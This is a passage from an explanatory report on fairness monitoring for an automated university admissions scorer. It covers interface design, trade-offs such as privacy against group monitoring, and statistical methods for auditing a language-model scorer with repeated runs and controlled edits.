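The study combined these needs with research on job design to produce twelve considerations for interfaces. They are a good source of ideas, but workshops can't show whether an interface helps people catch more unfair scores.

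**When the search finds nothing.** Biewer and colleagues describe a normalised score of 1 as "as fair as possible", so Unica could easily mistake an empty search for proof of fairness. A score of 0.9 displayed beside an applicant's name will look like a good mark for fairness, and a green tick would be worse.

A more accurate message would be "No breach found in 3,000 comparisons. This does not show that the score is fair." Engineers could add how often the monitor missed planted faults in tests, such as one in four. But Unica would see the message about 4,000 times per round and soon stop reading it. Leaving unflagged files unmarked and putting one statement at the top of the list may work better. The university can test either version by asking staff what they may conclude about an unflagged applicant.

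When the monitor finds a counterpart, the screen should label it as invented, highlight only the facts that differ, and show which of the two scored higher and how large a difference the contract permits.

The search returns the counterpart with the lowest raw fairness score, who may be quite unlike the applicant. Mamman and colleagues use counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would alter the result. The monitor could similarly show Unica the nearest counterpart that breaks the contract, as well as the worst one.

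A small graph would help her more than either. By running the system about 20 more times, the monitor could plot how Alexa's score would change if her university ranked up to ten places higher or lower. A sudden jump at one place would suggest an isolated fault, whereas a score that repeatedly rose and fell would suggest that the system handles the ranking badly in general.

### Where the demands conflict

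Searching longer and among more unusual counterparts finds more unfairness, but it also gives Unica more alerts than she can check. Engineers can reduce this problem by running a narrow search while she works and a wide one overnight for technicians, who look for faults in the system instead of judging applicants. But engineers can't decide how many unfair scores the university should tolerate to spare her a given number of false alarms. If they simply set a default time limit, they will make that decision without anyone noticing.

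**Privacy against knowledge of group harm.** Keeping data on ethnic origin with an outside body eases this conflict. A buyer can't assume that a group monitor protects privacy, since Baumeister and colleagues leave formal privacy guarantees for FairMon to future work. Adding random noise to published counts, a common technique, works for thousands of people. But with three alerts, enough noise to hide one person would also hide any pattern.

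The university still has to decide whether to ask applicants about their ethnic origin and which categories to offer. It also has to set a minimum group size for publishing results. A high minimum protects members of small minorities from exposure but leaves those minorities unmonitored.

Seeing their counterparts would help applicants contest their scores, but it would also help them game the system by copying those counterparts. Gaming is a more serious problem when the system uses facts that applicants can change quickly, such as the wording of a cover letter, than when it uses facts they can't, such as which university they attended.

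Many of these tricks also depend on a fault. If Alexa's counterpart shows that a lower-ranked university earns a higher score, the university should repair the system, and there will then be nothing to copy. Engineers can therefore ease the conflict by releasing results after the round has ended and the repairs are complete. However, an applicant who then challenges a decision successfully may be too late to get a place that year. How much delay is acceptable is a value choice, and applicants should have a say in it.

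### When the decision system is a language model

Suppose the university replaces its scoring software with a language model that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their CV and letter. The same application may now get different scores on different runs. The input is also free text, and there is no obvious way to measure how different two letters are.

**Varying outputs.** Random variation can cause false alarms in a monitor that looks for the worst case. Suppose scores for the same file vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the monitor scores 1,000 counterparts once each, and the model treats them all alike, the highest score will still probably be about 16 points above the average, and the monitor would report that counterpart as evidence of unfairness.

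To avoid this, it should run both files again and use only the new scores. With n new runs of each file, the margin of error for the difference between the averages is:

Margin of error (95%) = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

With 20 runs of each file, the margin is about 3 points. The original rule by Dwork and colleagues also suits a language model better than the version for single scores, because it compares people's chances of each outcome. To apply it, the monitor could estimate how often each file's score would fall below the rejection threshold.

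*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) uses a similar idea for written answers. One of its prompts describes Abigail, a 28-year-old applying to be a police officer, and asks how likely she is to succeed. To compare women and men, for example, the method collects two sets of answers about women and one about men. It treats a difference between women and men as a sign of bias only if it is larger than the ordinary variation between the two sets about women.

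**Distance between texts.** A separate AI model can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Gupta and colleagues use embeddings to monitor image classifiers and plan to extend the method to text. In their tests, stronger distortion of an image usually led to fewer reported breaches. They suspect that badly distorted images no longer counted as similar to the originals, so classifying them differently was not a breach.

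The same weakness could hide discrimination. If an embedding places two otherwise identical CVs far apart because one has a Nigerian name, the contract will allow a larger difference between their scores, and the monitor would not report unequal treatment within that limit.

Engineers can avoid the problem by changing only details that people have agreed should not matter. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used controlled changes to invented résumés to test models that summarise résumés or rank applicants. Models that retrieve résumés for a job could react as strongly to changes unrelated to race or gender as to demographic ones. The paper suggests that some apparent bias may come from a general oversensitivity to small changes.

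If the score changes when the monitor swaps Alexa's name, the monitor should also try a harmless edit, such as a different layout. If both edits change the score equally, the model is treating people arbitrarily, whereas a much larger change from the name swap points to discrimination.

**Weights and consistency.** Two other methods go beyond single edits. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) has a language model act as a recruiter, using data from a European freelance marketplace. It adapts an experiment that labour economists use on human recruiters to measure how much weight the model gives each part of a profile, and whether those weights differ between social groups. A university could compare the results with the qualities it says it values.

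*Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) aims to make a model's answers more consistent by requiring similar predictions for similar pairs of questions and answer options, and different predictions for dissimilar pairs. The second requirement addresses the half of Aristotle's principle that Unica's monitor doesn't cover, but somebody must still supply the measure of distance between pairs.

These methods test or steer a model, but Unica needs a warning about a live decision. The university could build one from controlled edits and repeated runs. Running the original file and ten edited versions 20 times each would take 220 runs per applicant, or about 900,000 for all 4,096. Checking only the 1,000 or so applicants below the threshold would reduce this to about 220,000. If the supplier updated the model during the round, the university would have to start again, because the earlier runs would no longer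 be good evidence about the model in use.
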